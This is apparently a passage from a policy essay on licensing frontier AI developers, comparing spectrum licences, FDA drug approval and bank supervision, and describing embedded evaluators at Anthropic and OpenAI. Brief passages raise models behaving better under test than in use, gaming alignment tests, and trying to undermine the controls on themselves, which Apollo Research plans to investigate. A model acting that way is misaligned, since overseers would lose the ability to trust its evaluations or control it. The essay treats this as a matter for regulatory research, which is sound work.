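In every row, the licensees can outspend the newcomer if they act together. They could buy the spare licence and leave it unused, or pay lobbyists and lawyers to stop the government from issuing it, which is one reason economists worry about regulatory capture. A monopolist can do this alone, but two licensees have to cooperate because blocking the newcomer is worth only 311 to each, and each would rather the other paid.

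Customers would gain 378 from a third company. Customers and the new company together would gain more than the two licensees would lose, but that gain may be spread over millions of people who never hear about the decision.

Licence rent is the extra profit a licensee earns because others are kept out. It is less than the profit in the table, which must also cover fixed costs, such as building a network or training a model. Suppose these come to 200 a year. Without a cap, four companies would enter, since each would earn 256, and a fifth would stay out because it would earn only 178. A cap of two raises each licensee's profit from 256 to 711, so the licence rent is 455. If the fixed costs were 500, only two companies would enter even without a cap, and the cap would create no rent.

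Frontier AI may now be close to that second case because entry is so expensive. But as entry gets cheaper, a cap that cost customers nothing when officials introduced it can become valuable to the licensees, who would then have a reason to defend it.

The model assumes the companies don't cooperate on price. If two licensees acted as one, they would share the monopoly profit and earn 800 each instead of 711. Parker and Roller's results suggest this is a realistic worry.

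An auction can transfer much of the rent to the government, but customers still pay 46.7. An auction also gives the government a reason to issue too few licences, because in the model a single licence could raise up to 1,600, while four could raise at most 1,024 in total.

### Keeping a capped market open

When the FCC issued the new mobile licences in the 1990s, it limited how much spectrum one company could hold, a rule it dropped in 2003. No company could have more than 45 of the 180 megahertz available for mobile services in an area, so using all of it required at least four companies. Unlike a quota on licences, a limit on holdings therefore sets a minimum number of companies rather than a maximum. The closest AI equivalent would be a limit on one developer's share of computing power.

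It also required licensees to build networks that reached a set share of the population by fixed dates. This requirement stops an established company from buying a licence just to keep a competitor out. A similar condition would be odd for frontier AI, because it would oblige licensees to keep training models even when they thought a pause would be safer.

The FCC reserved some licences for small companies and let them pay in instalments. Small firms and other favoured groups accounted for 484 of the 608 winners in its early auctions, according to RCR Wireless' *SPECTRUM AUCTIONS WORK, FCC TELLS CONGRESS IN 42-PAGE REPORT*. But the largest of the small-business bidders, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion in 1996 and went bankrupt two years later. The FCC tried to take the licences back, and valuable frequencies lay idle for years before the Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that it could not cancel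 a bankrupt company's licences for failure to pay. An AI agency that planned to withdraw licences from failing developers would need to settle in advance what happens to a licence in bankruptcy.

The British auction of 2000 is the best-documented attempt to let a newcomer into a capped market. The government was selling licences for third-generation (3G) mobile phones, with faster internet access. Britain had four mobile companies, and engineers at first thought there was room for only four licences. Binmore and Klemperer feared that no newcomer would bother to bid against companies that already had masts, customers and well-known brands, so they designed an auction with a final round of sealed bids to give outsiders a better chance. Then the engineers found room for a fifth licence. This largely solved the problem, because each company could win only one licence, so at least one had to go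 to a newcomer.

The government also reserved the largest licence for a newcomer. Every licensee had to build a network covering 80 per cent of the population by 2007. Two of the existing companies agreed to let the newcomer's customers use their older networks while it built its own. A similar rule for AI might give a new licensee access to the other licensees' data centres, but they would resist it as strongly as two of the British companies did when they took the government to court.

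Thirteen companies took part, nine of them newcomers. After seven weeks and 150 rounds, the government had raised £22.5 billion, five to ten times what the press had predicted. TIW, backed by Hutchison Whampoa of Hong Kong, won the reserved licence for about £4.4 billion, and the four existing companies won the others.

The reservation probably cost taxpayers some money. According to the National Audit Office's *The Auction of Radio Spectrum for the Third Generation of Mobile Telephones* (2001), the bidding indicated that BT, an existing company, would have paid more for the largest licence than the newcomer did. Most newcomers also bid on the smaller licences, so offering a fifth licence probably did more for competition than reserving the largest one.

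The Netherlands held an auction a few months later, with five licences and five existing companies. Only one weak newcomer entered, and the sale raised $2.5 billion instead of the $8.5 billion the government had forecast. Turkey's mistake was to auction two licences one after the other and use the winning price of the first as the minimum price of the second. A bidder offered so much for the first that no competitor would match it for the second, a strategy that *Predatory Bidding in Sequential Auctions* analyses. The plan only partly worked, because Turkey already had two mobile operators and the government awarded another licence to Turk Telekom, the national telephone company, at the price the winner had bid.

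Before the British government could sell any licences, it had to decide how many to issue. The existing companies wanted "the market" to decide. Binmore and Klemperer objected that the phone companies' customers don't bid in an auction. If bidders choose the number, they will tend to choose a small one, because companies' combined profits are highest under monopoly. The National Audit Office called the choice a difficult judgement. Six licences would have meant more competition, but each might have included too little spectrum to carry video, and nobody knew whether the market could support six companies.

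The British market did not support five operators. Hutchison opened its network, Three, in 2003, but Orange and T-Mobile merged their British businesses in 2010, and Vodafone and Three merged theirs in 2025. Britain now has three mobile network operators, fewer than before the auction. The entrant licence gave customers another network for about two decades. But an agency that wants a market to stay open also has to control mergers for as long as the licences last.

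### Wheeler's case against licensing AI

Tom Wheeler chaired the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences, from 2013 to 2017 and had earlier run the mobile industry's trade association. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he draws on this experience to argue against the licensing agency that Sam Altman had proposed. Wheeler recalls that broadcasting licences were meant to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices as well as to prevent interference. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed. The licences made their holders rich, and the holders used the money to gain political influence. Wheeler expects an AI licence to become a "golden ticket" in the same way.

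Wheeler also thinks that licensing would miss much of the problem. Small, freely available models can be used for fraud or produce discriminatory results, and a licence for the largest models wouldn't cover them. He compares such models to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station that consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he thinks "pirate AI" would be just as easy to set up.

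Wheeler would keep two parts of Altman's proposal, safety standards and a specialised agency to enforce them, but would apply them to everyone. His model is the FCC's treatment of ordinary electronics. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo gave off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet the agency's limits on interference. The FCC didn't regulate how the toy worked or limit how many companies could make one.

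Wheeler's warning about licensees' political power is well founded, but it applies mainly to scarce licences. He calls a licence inherently anti-competitive because it excludes people without one. Driving licences also exclude people but hardly enrich the drivers who hold them. The cellular licences were valuable because the FCC issued only two per city. An AI licence open to every qualified developer would create much less rent, unless its conditions were so expensive that few could meet them. Wheeler's example of Elmo is close to approval regulation, since a manufacturer has to show that such a device meets the FCC's limits before selling it.

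The comparison with pirate radio is weaker for frontier models than for small ones, because training a frontier model takes a data centre with tens of thousands of chips, which is easier to find than a hidden transmitter. Once a developer has published a model's weights, however, unlicensed copies are a worse problem than pirate stations. A pirate station is usually weaker than a licensed one and affects one neighbourhood, while an unlicensed copy of a dangerous model can do as much as the original and can be used anywhere.

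Wheeler is right that AI models are "not a scarce commodity like the airwaves". One developer's training run doesn't stop another's from working. Developers compete for chips and electricity, but manufacturers can make more chips, and ordinary markets already decide who gets them. So nothing in the technology sets a maximum number of AI developers.

One could still argue that an extra developer creates a kind of interference, because it adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone. Coase's remedy wouldn't work here, because a developer can't bargain with every person it might endanger, as two radio stations can over a noisy signal. That is a good reason for safety rules, but it doesn't determine how many developers there should be. The British government could settle on five licences partly because engineers had worked out how much spectrum a 3G network needed. An AI agency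 choosing between four licences and eight would have no such calculation, and the existing developers would have a strong incentive to argue for four.

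## Drug approval as a precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges each new drug separately, and nobody may sell the drug until the agency approves it. The FDA doesn't limit how many companies may make drugs or how many drugs may treat one disease. The number of companies depends largely on how many can afford to produce the evidence needed for approval.

Congress created this system in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing an antifreeze ingredient had killed more than 100 people. *Certified Safe* recounts that the maker had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. The 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. (Under OpenAI's 2026 blueprint, a missed evaluation deadline would have the same effect.) In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth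 defects, mostly abroad, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval and proof that a drug works as well as that it is safe.

### Trials, approval and withdrawal

A company tests a new drug on animals and then, with the FDA's permission, on people. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients, sometimes thousands of them. The FDA sees the results on roughly the same schedule as the company, according to Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). The company then submits an application with all its data, and a review team has 6 to 10 months to decide.

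The burden of proof is on the company, so the FDA can keep a drug off the market without showing that it is dangerous. Carpenter (2004) points out in *Protection without Capture* that the agency never formally rejects a drug. It tells the company that the drug is not approvable, and the company may then submit more data. An official estimate from 1995 put the failure rate for applications at 40 to 50 per cent.

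Even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has only a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. The FDA therefore collects reports of harm after a drug goes on sale and can demand further studies, change the label or remove the drug from the market. Companies usually withdraw dangerous drugs themselves, because selling them would be ruinous.

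Drug companies are less diligent about the further studies they promise when a drug is approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments and submitted another 8 studies for review, which left 60 per cent outstanding. A company wants to stay on good terms with the agency because its future profits depend on its next drugs, but evidently that isn't always enough to make it finish the studies. An AI regulator that approved models in return for promises of later safety work could expect similar delays.

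### New drugs after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of the 1962 law in 1973. He counted new drugs before and after it:

| Period | New chemical entities per year | Other new drugs per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–54 | 39 | 303 |
| 1955–58 | 42 | 352 |
| 1959–62 | 44 | 239 |
| 1963–66 | 17 | 120 |
| 1967–70 | 15 | 69 |

A new chemical entity is a drug whose active chemical has never been sold before, unlike other new drugs such as new combinations of existing chemicals. Peltzman estimated how many new chemical entities there would have been without the law by taking the relationship between their number and the size of the drug market before 1962 and projecting it forward. The projection showed no fall, so he attributed the whole of the actual fall to the law.

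Peltzman found little evidence that the fall in new drugs came from keeping out ineffective ones. He judged this by how sales of new drugs changed once doctors had tried them. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic summary, puts his estimate of the harm from missing drugs at $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death. He also found that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and raised prices by reducing competition.

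Economists soon challenged his method, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in a comment with the same title as Peltzman's article, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. An obvious weakness is that a before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effects from those of everything else that changed around 1962. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies too, and they might have become more cautious without a new law. Researchers may also have already made the easiest discoveries. The number of other new drugs, at least, was falling before the law passed.

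In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas addressed part of this problem by comparing the United States with Britain, whose companies faced looser rules in the 1960s. During that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall shows what would have happened in the United States anyway, American regulation accounts for the remaining factor of about two, which is still a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

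None of these studies provides much evidence about disasters that the law prevented, because nobody can count them. This gap matters even more for AI, where the main reason for licensing is to prevent rare catastrophes. A Peltzman-style study of an AI licence would fairly easily detect products kept off the market, but hardly any of the catastrophes that the licence prevented.

Carpenter cites a 1990 study by Thomas, which found that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation more among small firms than among large ones. But small companies still do drug research, and many now discover a drug and then sell it, or the whole company, to a larger one that can pay for the late trials. Carpenter and Ezell note that the firm applying to the FDA doesn't have to be the one that discovered the drug. Under a strict licence, an AI start-up could similarly survive by selling its model to an established developer,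 but this would leave the number of independent developers unchanged.

### Development costs and fees

Estimates of what it costs to develop a drug differ widely. In 2016 Joseph DiMasi and two colleagues put it at $2.6 billion, using confidential data on 106 drugs from ten companies. About $1.4 billion of that was actual spending, including spending on drugs that failed. The other $1.2 billion was the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. In 2020 Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public company accounts for 63 drugs and found a median of about $1 billion, including those forgone returns. Outsiders can't check the confidential data, the public accounts cover mainly smaller companies, and neither sample represents the whole industry.

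Both figures also overstate the cost of regulation, because a careful company would run some trials anyway. The FDA's fee for an application with clinical data passed $4 million in 2024, about 0.4 per cent of the lower estimate, and the agency can waive it for a small company's first application. Carpenter and Ezell likewise argue that most of the cost of approval regulation in general comes from the experiments before the decision. Cutting the application fee for an AI licence would therefore do little to help start-ups if the tests remained expensive.

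Congress introduced the fees in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. By 2024, fees supplied $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products. The median review of a new drug took 32.5 months in 1980 and 11 months in 2022, according to *Certified Safe*, but the fees don't explain the whole drop. Congress's audit office found that the average review had already fallen from 33 months for applications submitted in 1987 to 19 months for those submitted in 1992. Ernst Berndt and colleagues concluded in 2005 that the fees had sped up reviews beyond the earlier trend, without a significant increase in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

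Deadlines may make approvals less reliable, however. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to run into safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, an AI regulator with a 60-day deadline should worry most about the approvals it gives just before time runs out.

Easier approval can also bring in competitors. *Peltzman Revisited* examines changes in 2017 that lowered barriers for makers of generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. More companies entered and prices fell. The study estimates that cheaper copies discourage some innovation, but that the gains to customers more than make up for it.

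### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

Large drug companies tend to get faster approvals. One explanation is regulatory capture, meaning that they have influenced the agency to serve their interests. In Carpenter's model, the same advantage can arise even when companies have no political influence and make equally safe products.

The regulator in the model wants to protect its reputation. If it approves a dangerous drug, the harm damages that reputation, and a recall doesn't repair it because everyone can see that the approval was a mistake. But the regulator also has a reason not to delay, because patients complain while they wait. As the trials go on, it observes how much harm the drug does and updates its estimate of the danger.

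A drug regulator waits to approve a drug until its expected benefit exceeds its estimated danger by some margin. The estimate could be wrong, and more data might reveal the error before the drug does harm. The more uncertain the estimate, the larger the margin.

Some of the uncertainty is about the company. A careless company may make all its drugs a bit more dangerous, and the regulator learns about this from each application. After a review of length t, its remaining uncertainty about a drug (the variance of its estimate) is

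1 ÷ [1 ÷ (s + v) + t ÷ σ²]

where s is how much drugs vary in danger, v is the uncertainty about the company, and σ² is the amount of chance in the trial results. In the model, v is 1 for an unknown company. If the company has M approved drugs and no others under review, v is 1 ÷ (1 + M).

Suppose s and σ² are both 1, and the regulator wants to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5. It needs 1.5 units of trial time for an unknown company but only 1.09 for one with nine approved drugs, which is 27 per cent less. (Carpenter's regulator has a more complicated stopping rule, but familiarity works in the same direction.) A company with a somewhat worse safety record than average can even get its drug approved sooner than an unknown company with an identical drug, because the regulator knows more about it.

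A newcomer's handicap shrinks quickly after its first success. In this example, one approved drug cuts the time to 1.33 units, and that reduction is a third of the most that any track record could bring. The first application is by far the hardest, so help for newcomers would do the most good at that stage.

Being first in a market gives a second advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients press the regulator for a drug mainly when they have no treatment at all. If the first drug for a disease cures 40 per cent of patients, a second that works equally well cures only 40 per cent of the remaining 60 per cent, or 24 per cent of the original group. The regulator is under less pressure to approve it and takes longer. The history of AIDS drugs fits this assumption. Protesters besieged the FDA to get a new drug approved, but chained themselves to the floor of the New York Stock Exchange over the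 price of an existing one, AZT.

Delay itself is a third advantage for large companies, which can better afford to wait, even if the regulator treats everyone alike.

Research on actual approvals supports parts of the model. Mary Olson studied drugs approved from 1990 to 1992 and found shorter reviews for companies with more employees, more research spending and more applications. Carpenter's account predicts that large companies' advantage will shrink or disappear once researchers control for the number of earlier applications, whereas capture could favour a big company on its first application. His model assumes that companies don't change what they submit in response to the regulator, and that the agency remembers everything. High staff turnover would weaken that memory, which might benefit well-known companies.

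The familiarity effect would probably be strong for AI, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release several models a year and a regulator would soon know these companies far better than it knew any newcomer. The advantage of being first would probably be weaker, since Carpenter finds that it shrinks when new products arrive quickly. Both effects would remain even if politicians and lobbyists had no influence over the agency.

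Approval can also help newcomers. A hospital that has never heard of a company may still buy its drug because the FDA has approved it. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) models this effect on buyers' trust. Official approval might similarly make a bank more willing to choose an unknown AI developer over a famous one.

### An FDA for AI

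Carpenter and Ezell ask whether the conditions that make drug approval work also hold for frontier AI. They conclude that many of them don't hold yet:

| What the regulator relies on | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A product that stays the same | A molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Known kinds of harm | Liver damage, for example, with decades of data | Possibly harms that nobody has imagined |
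| Tests it can observe | Registered trials, with outside doctors and statisticians | Mostly company tests, often poorly documented |
| Little danger before sale | A failed drug sits on a shelf | Someone can steal the weights |

They also suggest, without proof, that approval regulation may work only in an industry with fairly few firms, because the agency has to know who is developing what. If both this and Carpenter's model are correct, approval regulation needs an industry with few firms and also tends to protect those firms.

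Carpenter and Ezell don't think the obstacles are permanent. The federal drug law of 1906 gave officials no veto over new drugs, and today's approval system developed over most of a century, alongside statistics and pharmacology. They would use milder rules, such as incident reporting, to build the knowledge an approval system needs. They concede that this plan has a serious flaw if the first incident to learn from is a catastrophe.

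*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, though like Amodei it takes aviation as its main model. It acknowledges Carpenter's finding that established companies get quicker approvals but calls the burden on small firms a "shallow challenge". It argues that few small firms would cross its compute threshold, and that the regulator could give those that did subsidies and extra attention. Yet it expects that the cost of training a model with the capabilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP run could fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If the threshold were lowered to keep covering models with those capabilities, the burden on small firms would no longer be minor. The paper mentions lighter duties for less risky models, which would help if the regulator can tell which models those are.

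The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices as well as drugs. Devices are a better comparison because many contain software, which changes after sale. The paper also recommends that regulators consider where people will use a model, how competent its users are, and whether the people it affects can avoid it. This makes it hard to approve a general-purpose model once and for all, since the same model may write advertisements for one customer and advise patients for another.

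The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organisation critical of the AI industry, concludes that FDA-style approval suits applications better than the models they are built on. For those models it looks to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system. But checks on applications don't cover theft of a model or its developer's own use of it. The institute's later report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), gives what is probably the strongest reason to borrow from the FDA anyway. Rich technology companies can budget for fines, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the agency can't sell its drug.

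### What could replace a clinical trial

A clinical trial works because the patients in it resemble later patients and because the drug acts the same way in both. Under those conditions, the mathematics is simple. If a test of n cases finds no failures, the true failure rate p is probably no higher than the value at which such luck would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A developer can quickly run a million test requests, so it could show a failure rate below about 3 in a million. A service that handles a billion requests a day might still fail 3,000 times a day. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. People trying to misuse a model search for requests that make it fail. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that a model may behave better under test than in use, which a drug cannot do.

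Some people compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that regulators apply to banks. Both examine bad scenarios instead of typical ones. But before the 2008 financial crisis, stress tests didn't include a steep enough fall in house prices, and AI testers can overlook a danger in the same way.

No single test could therefore replace a trial, and the regulator would need checks at several stages. Before training, it could examine the developer's security. During training, the developer could test intermediate versions of the model against its own forecasts, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and stop if the model turned out much more capable than expected. The most demanding tests would have to come before internal use.

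A developer could then release a model in steps, like the phases of a trial, starting with a few customers and adding more if nothing went wrong. The preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 looked a little like this. But a trial's protocol specifies in advance what will be measured and what result counts as success, and the government published no such plan.

The FDA already has a way of handling changes after release that might work for AI. Since 2022 the law has allowed it to approve a plan for future changes along with a medical device. The maker describes what it may change and how it will test each change, and it does not have to apply again if it follows the plan. An AI developer could get similar permission for routine updates and apply again only for a large gain in capability or a new kind of tool.

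It would be premature to write all these tests into law in detail. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and making the rules more specific as knowledge improves, because the risks are poorly understood and fixed tests can quickly become outdated. But this gives officials more discretion over what counts as safe, which probably makes familiarity with those officials more valuable. That would put newcomers at a disadvantage, because they can study a published test but can't easily match an established developer's years of conversations with regulators.

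Withdrawal is the one step that can be easier for AI than for drugs, as long as only the developer has the model's weights. In 1937 the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to track down the poisonous medicine, whereas Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

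## How closely a small number of developers can be supervised

People who want close supervision of frontier AI usually want outsiders working inside each company, which is more continuous than a drug reviewer's several months on one application. Such supervision takes a lot of expert time per developer, so it should be easier when there are few developers.

Suppose a regulator employs 100 experts. Forty do work that serves the whole industry, such as designing tests, and the other sixty each monitor one company. With thirty developers, each company gets two of these experts. With ten it gets six, and with four it gets fifteen.

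A cap that cut the number of developers from ten to four would probably achieve less than this suggests. If the remaining four took over the other companies' chips, staff and customers, the sixty experts would have roughly as many models and training runs to check as before. They would save some effort because they would have to learn four security systems instead of ten.

A government could also get the higher ratio by hiring. Keeping fifteen experts on each of ten developers takes ninety more people. At $600,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $54 million a year, or about 0.14 per cent of Anthropic's annualised spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Fees could easily cover that. Finding ninety people who understand frontier training and would prefer inspecting it to doing it would be harder. A cap is therefore a sensible way to get closer supervision only if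 experts, rather than money, are scarce.

The existing public bodies are small. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and people who work on promoting AI. In the United States, Congress allotted CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is about $10 million per operating power reactor, although part of it pays for other work. The AI figures are a year or more old, so these bodies may have grown. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, published in the specialist newsletter Transformer in April 2026, still criticized official testing.

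Staff numbers are also a poor measure of legal power. The British institute tests models by agreement with the companies, while the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can fine companies.

### Evidence from bank supervision

It is hard to tell from simple comparisons whether more attention from supervisors makes a company safer, because supervisors spend more time on risky companies, which can make their attention look harmful. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) avoids this problem by using a quirk of the US Federal Reserve.

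The Federal Reserve supervises banks through twelve districts, whose boundaries date from 1913. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. Each district has its own supervisors, who concentrate on the biggest banks in their district. A medium-sized bank therefore gets more attention if it is among the largest in its district than if it is based in a district with many larger banks.

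Hirtle and colleagues confirmed this with confidential records of supervisors' working hours from 2006 to 2014. Roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice the hours expected from their size, complexity, performance and official risk ratings. The economists then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts.

Bad loans as a share of lending were 15 to 25 per cent lower at the closely watched banks. Their earnings were also steadier, and the difference in risk was larger during downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The economists estimated that 20 per cent more supervisory hours were associated with 9 to 10 per cent less volatile earnings. This lower volatility reduced the risk of default about as much as 1.5 to 2 percentage points of extra capital.

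These banks didn't earn less or grow noticeably more slowly. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) reported in a summary of an early version of their paper that lower risk came with lower stock returns, but their 2019 revision found no meaningful difference in returns.

This is good evidence that attention matters, but the economists couldn't observe how good the supervision was, or rule out that the top banks differed in some other way, such as facing weaker competition. They also don't know how attention reduced risk. Supervisors may have given risk managers inside the bank more influence, or passed on good practice from other banks. The study also left out the very largest banks, because no similar bank ranked lower elsewhere. Frontier AI developers probably have more in common with those banks than with medium-sized ones.

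The study also varied a bank's rank rather than the number of banks. Supervisors in every district gave extra time to a few large banks, even though the districts had between 57 and 157 banks with more than $500 million in assets. An AI regulator with thirty developers would probably do the same, watching the top five closely and the rest much less. A cap would then do little to improve supervision of the top developers. It would mainly remove the developers that the regulator wasn't watching properly, which could still be valuable if laggards take more risks.

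### Evaluators inside the companies

Nobody has yet supervised a frontier developer as closely as the NRC supervises a reactor. The nearest equivalent is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with similar access to an employee's. The best-known example is METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including data on training compute and how Anthropic employees used AI.

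In October Anthropic announced a continuing arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can make METR remove sensitive information. METR may disclose that it has removed something and whether its findings depended on it.

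METR's first results from this kind of access came in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models (a tendency to pursue goals their developers didn't intend) posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. But it found the company's report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and it wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

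In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Access mattered most for comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

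The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged that those models might already have crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, citing expected progress rather than anything its current models had done. METR may or may not have influenced that decision, but nobody could have made the comparison from the public report alone.

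Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. A licensing agency could avoid this problem by reading the evidence itself and keeping it confidential.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each assesses an agreed subject. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

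Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of its models, and will check whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its announcement, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

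In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and thinks the pilot may satisfy the September accord with the White House, but not Altman's promise.

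In December Apollo complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Apollo could at least complain publicly, because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work.

None of these restrictions results from the number of developers. Six evaluators would face the same redactions whether Anthropic had three competitors or thirty.

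### Monitors without legal powers

When Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the government requires bank supervision and backs it with heavy fines, while a monitor invited by a company has neither advantage. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

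Hirtle and colleagues' description of bank supervision supports him. Supervisors usually begin by confidentially demanding that a bank fix a problem by a certain date. If it doesn't, they can issue a public order, fine the bank, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers. The study therefore measured the effect of attention from people with these powers, and attention from people without them might achieve much less. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in.

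The legislation Amodei proposed in November would give the evaluators legal backing, which would largely answer Karpf's point about penalties if Congress passed it. Until then, a company can ask evaluators it dislikes to leave.

Publicity also puts some pressure on developers. METR published serious criticism of Anthropic while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when a misleading statement about its business could have legal consequences. METR was therefore more independent than Karpf's argument suggests. But in both reviews METR agreed with the company that the overall risk was low, so neither review showed what would happen if an evaluator judged a profitable model too dangerous to use.

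Supervisors' legal powers can also weaken over time. Recent policies have made it harder for American bank examiners to issue and escalate criticism. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap these policies, partly because of the cyber risks from AI. Supervisors may achieve less under such limits even if they spend as many hours at a bank as before.

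### What inspectors can measure

Even with more time and full legal powers, supervisors would still lack knowledge they need. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. An auditor checks a claim against an agreed standard, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned in training to do well on those tests without becoming safer.

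Bank supervisors have an easier task than AI supervisors because they can count bad loans and learn within a few years whether their judgement was right. Fifteen AI experts per company might do no better than six if none of them knows what to look for. A larger team would be more useful for checking things that people already understand, such as whether a company protects its weights properly or runs the tests it has promised.

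Close access may also be the quickest way to develop better methods, since most of the relevant models and data are inside the companies. This is a reason to place good researchers in several companies, where they can see whether a warning sign is specific to one developer or common to all.

### Fewer companies to compare

Having few developers makes that kind of comparison harder. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a way to regulate local monopolies, such as water companies, when the regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. If the regulator sets each company's price to match its own costs, the company has no reason to cut them. Under Shleifer's proposal, which economists call yardstick competition, the regulator instead bases each company's price on the average costs of similar companies elsewhere. A company then keeps what it saves by cutting its costs and can't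 charge customers more to cover waste.

An AI regulator could apply the same idea to safety. Suppose a developer reports six serious incidents in a year. The regulator can't tell from this figure whether the developer was careless or whether such incidents are hard to avoid. If similar developers had two on average, carelessness looks more likely.

The comparison becomes more reliable with more companies. Suppose each developer's incident count depends partly on how hard the problem is for everyone and partly on its own conduct. The regulator estimates the common part by averaging the other N − 1 developers, whose conduct also varies. If their conduct varies independently, the typical error in judging one developer, as a share of the normal variation between developers, is

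1 ÷ √(N − 1)

The table sets this beside the sixty company experts from the earlier example.

| Developers | Experts for each | Error in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 15 | 58% |
| 10 | 6 | 33% |
| 30 | 2 | 19% |

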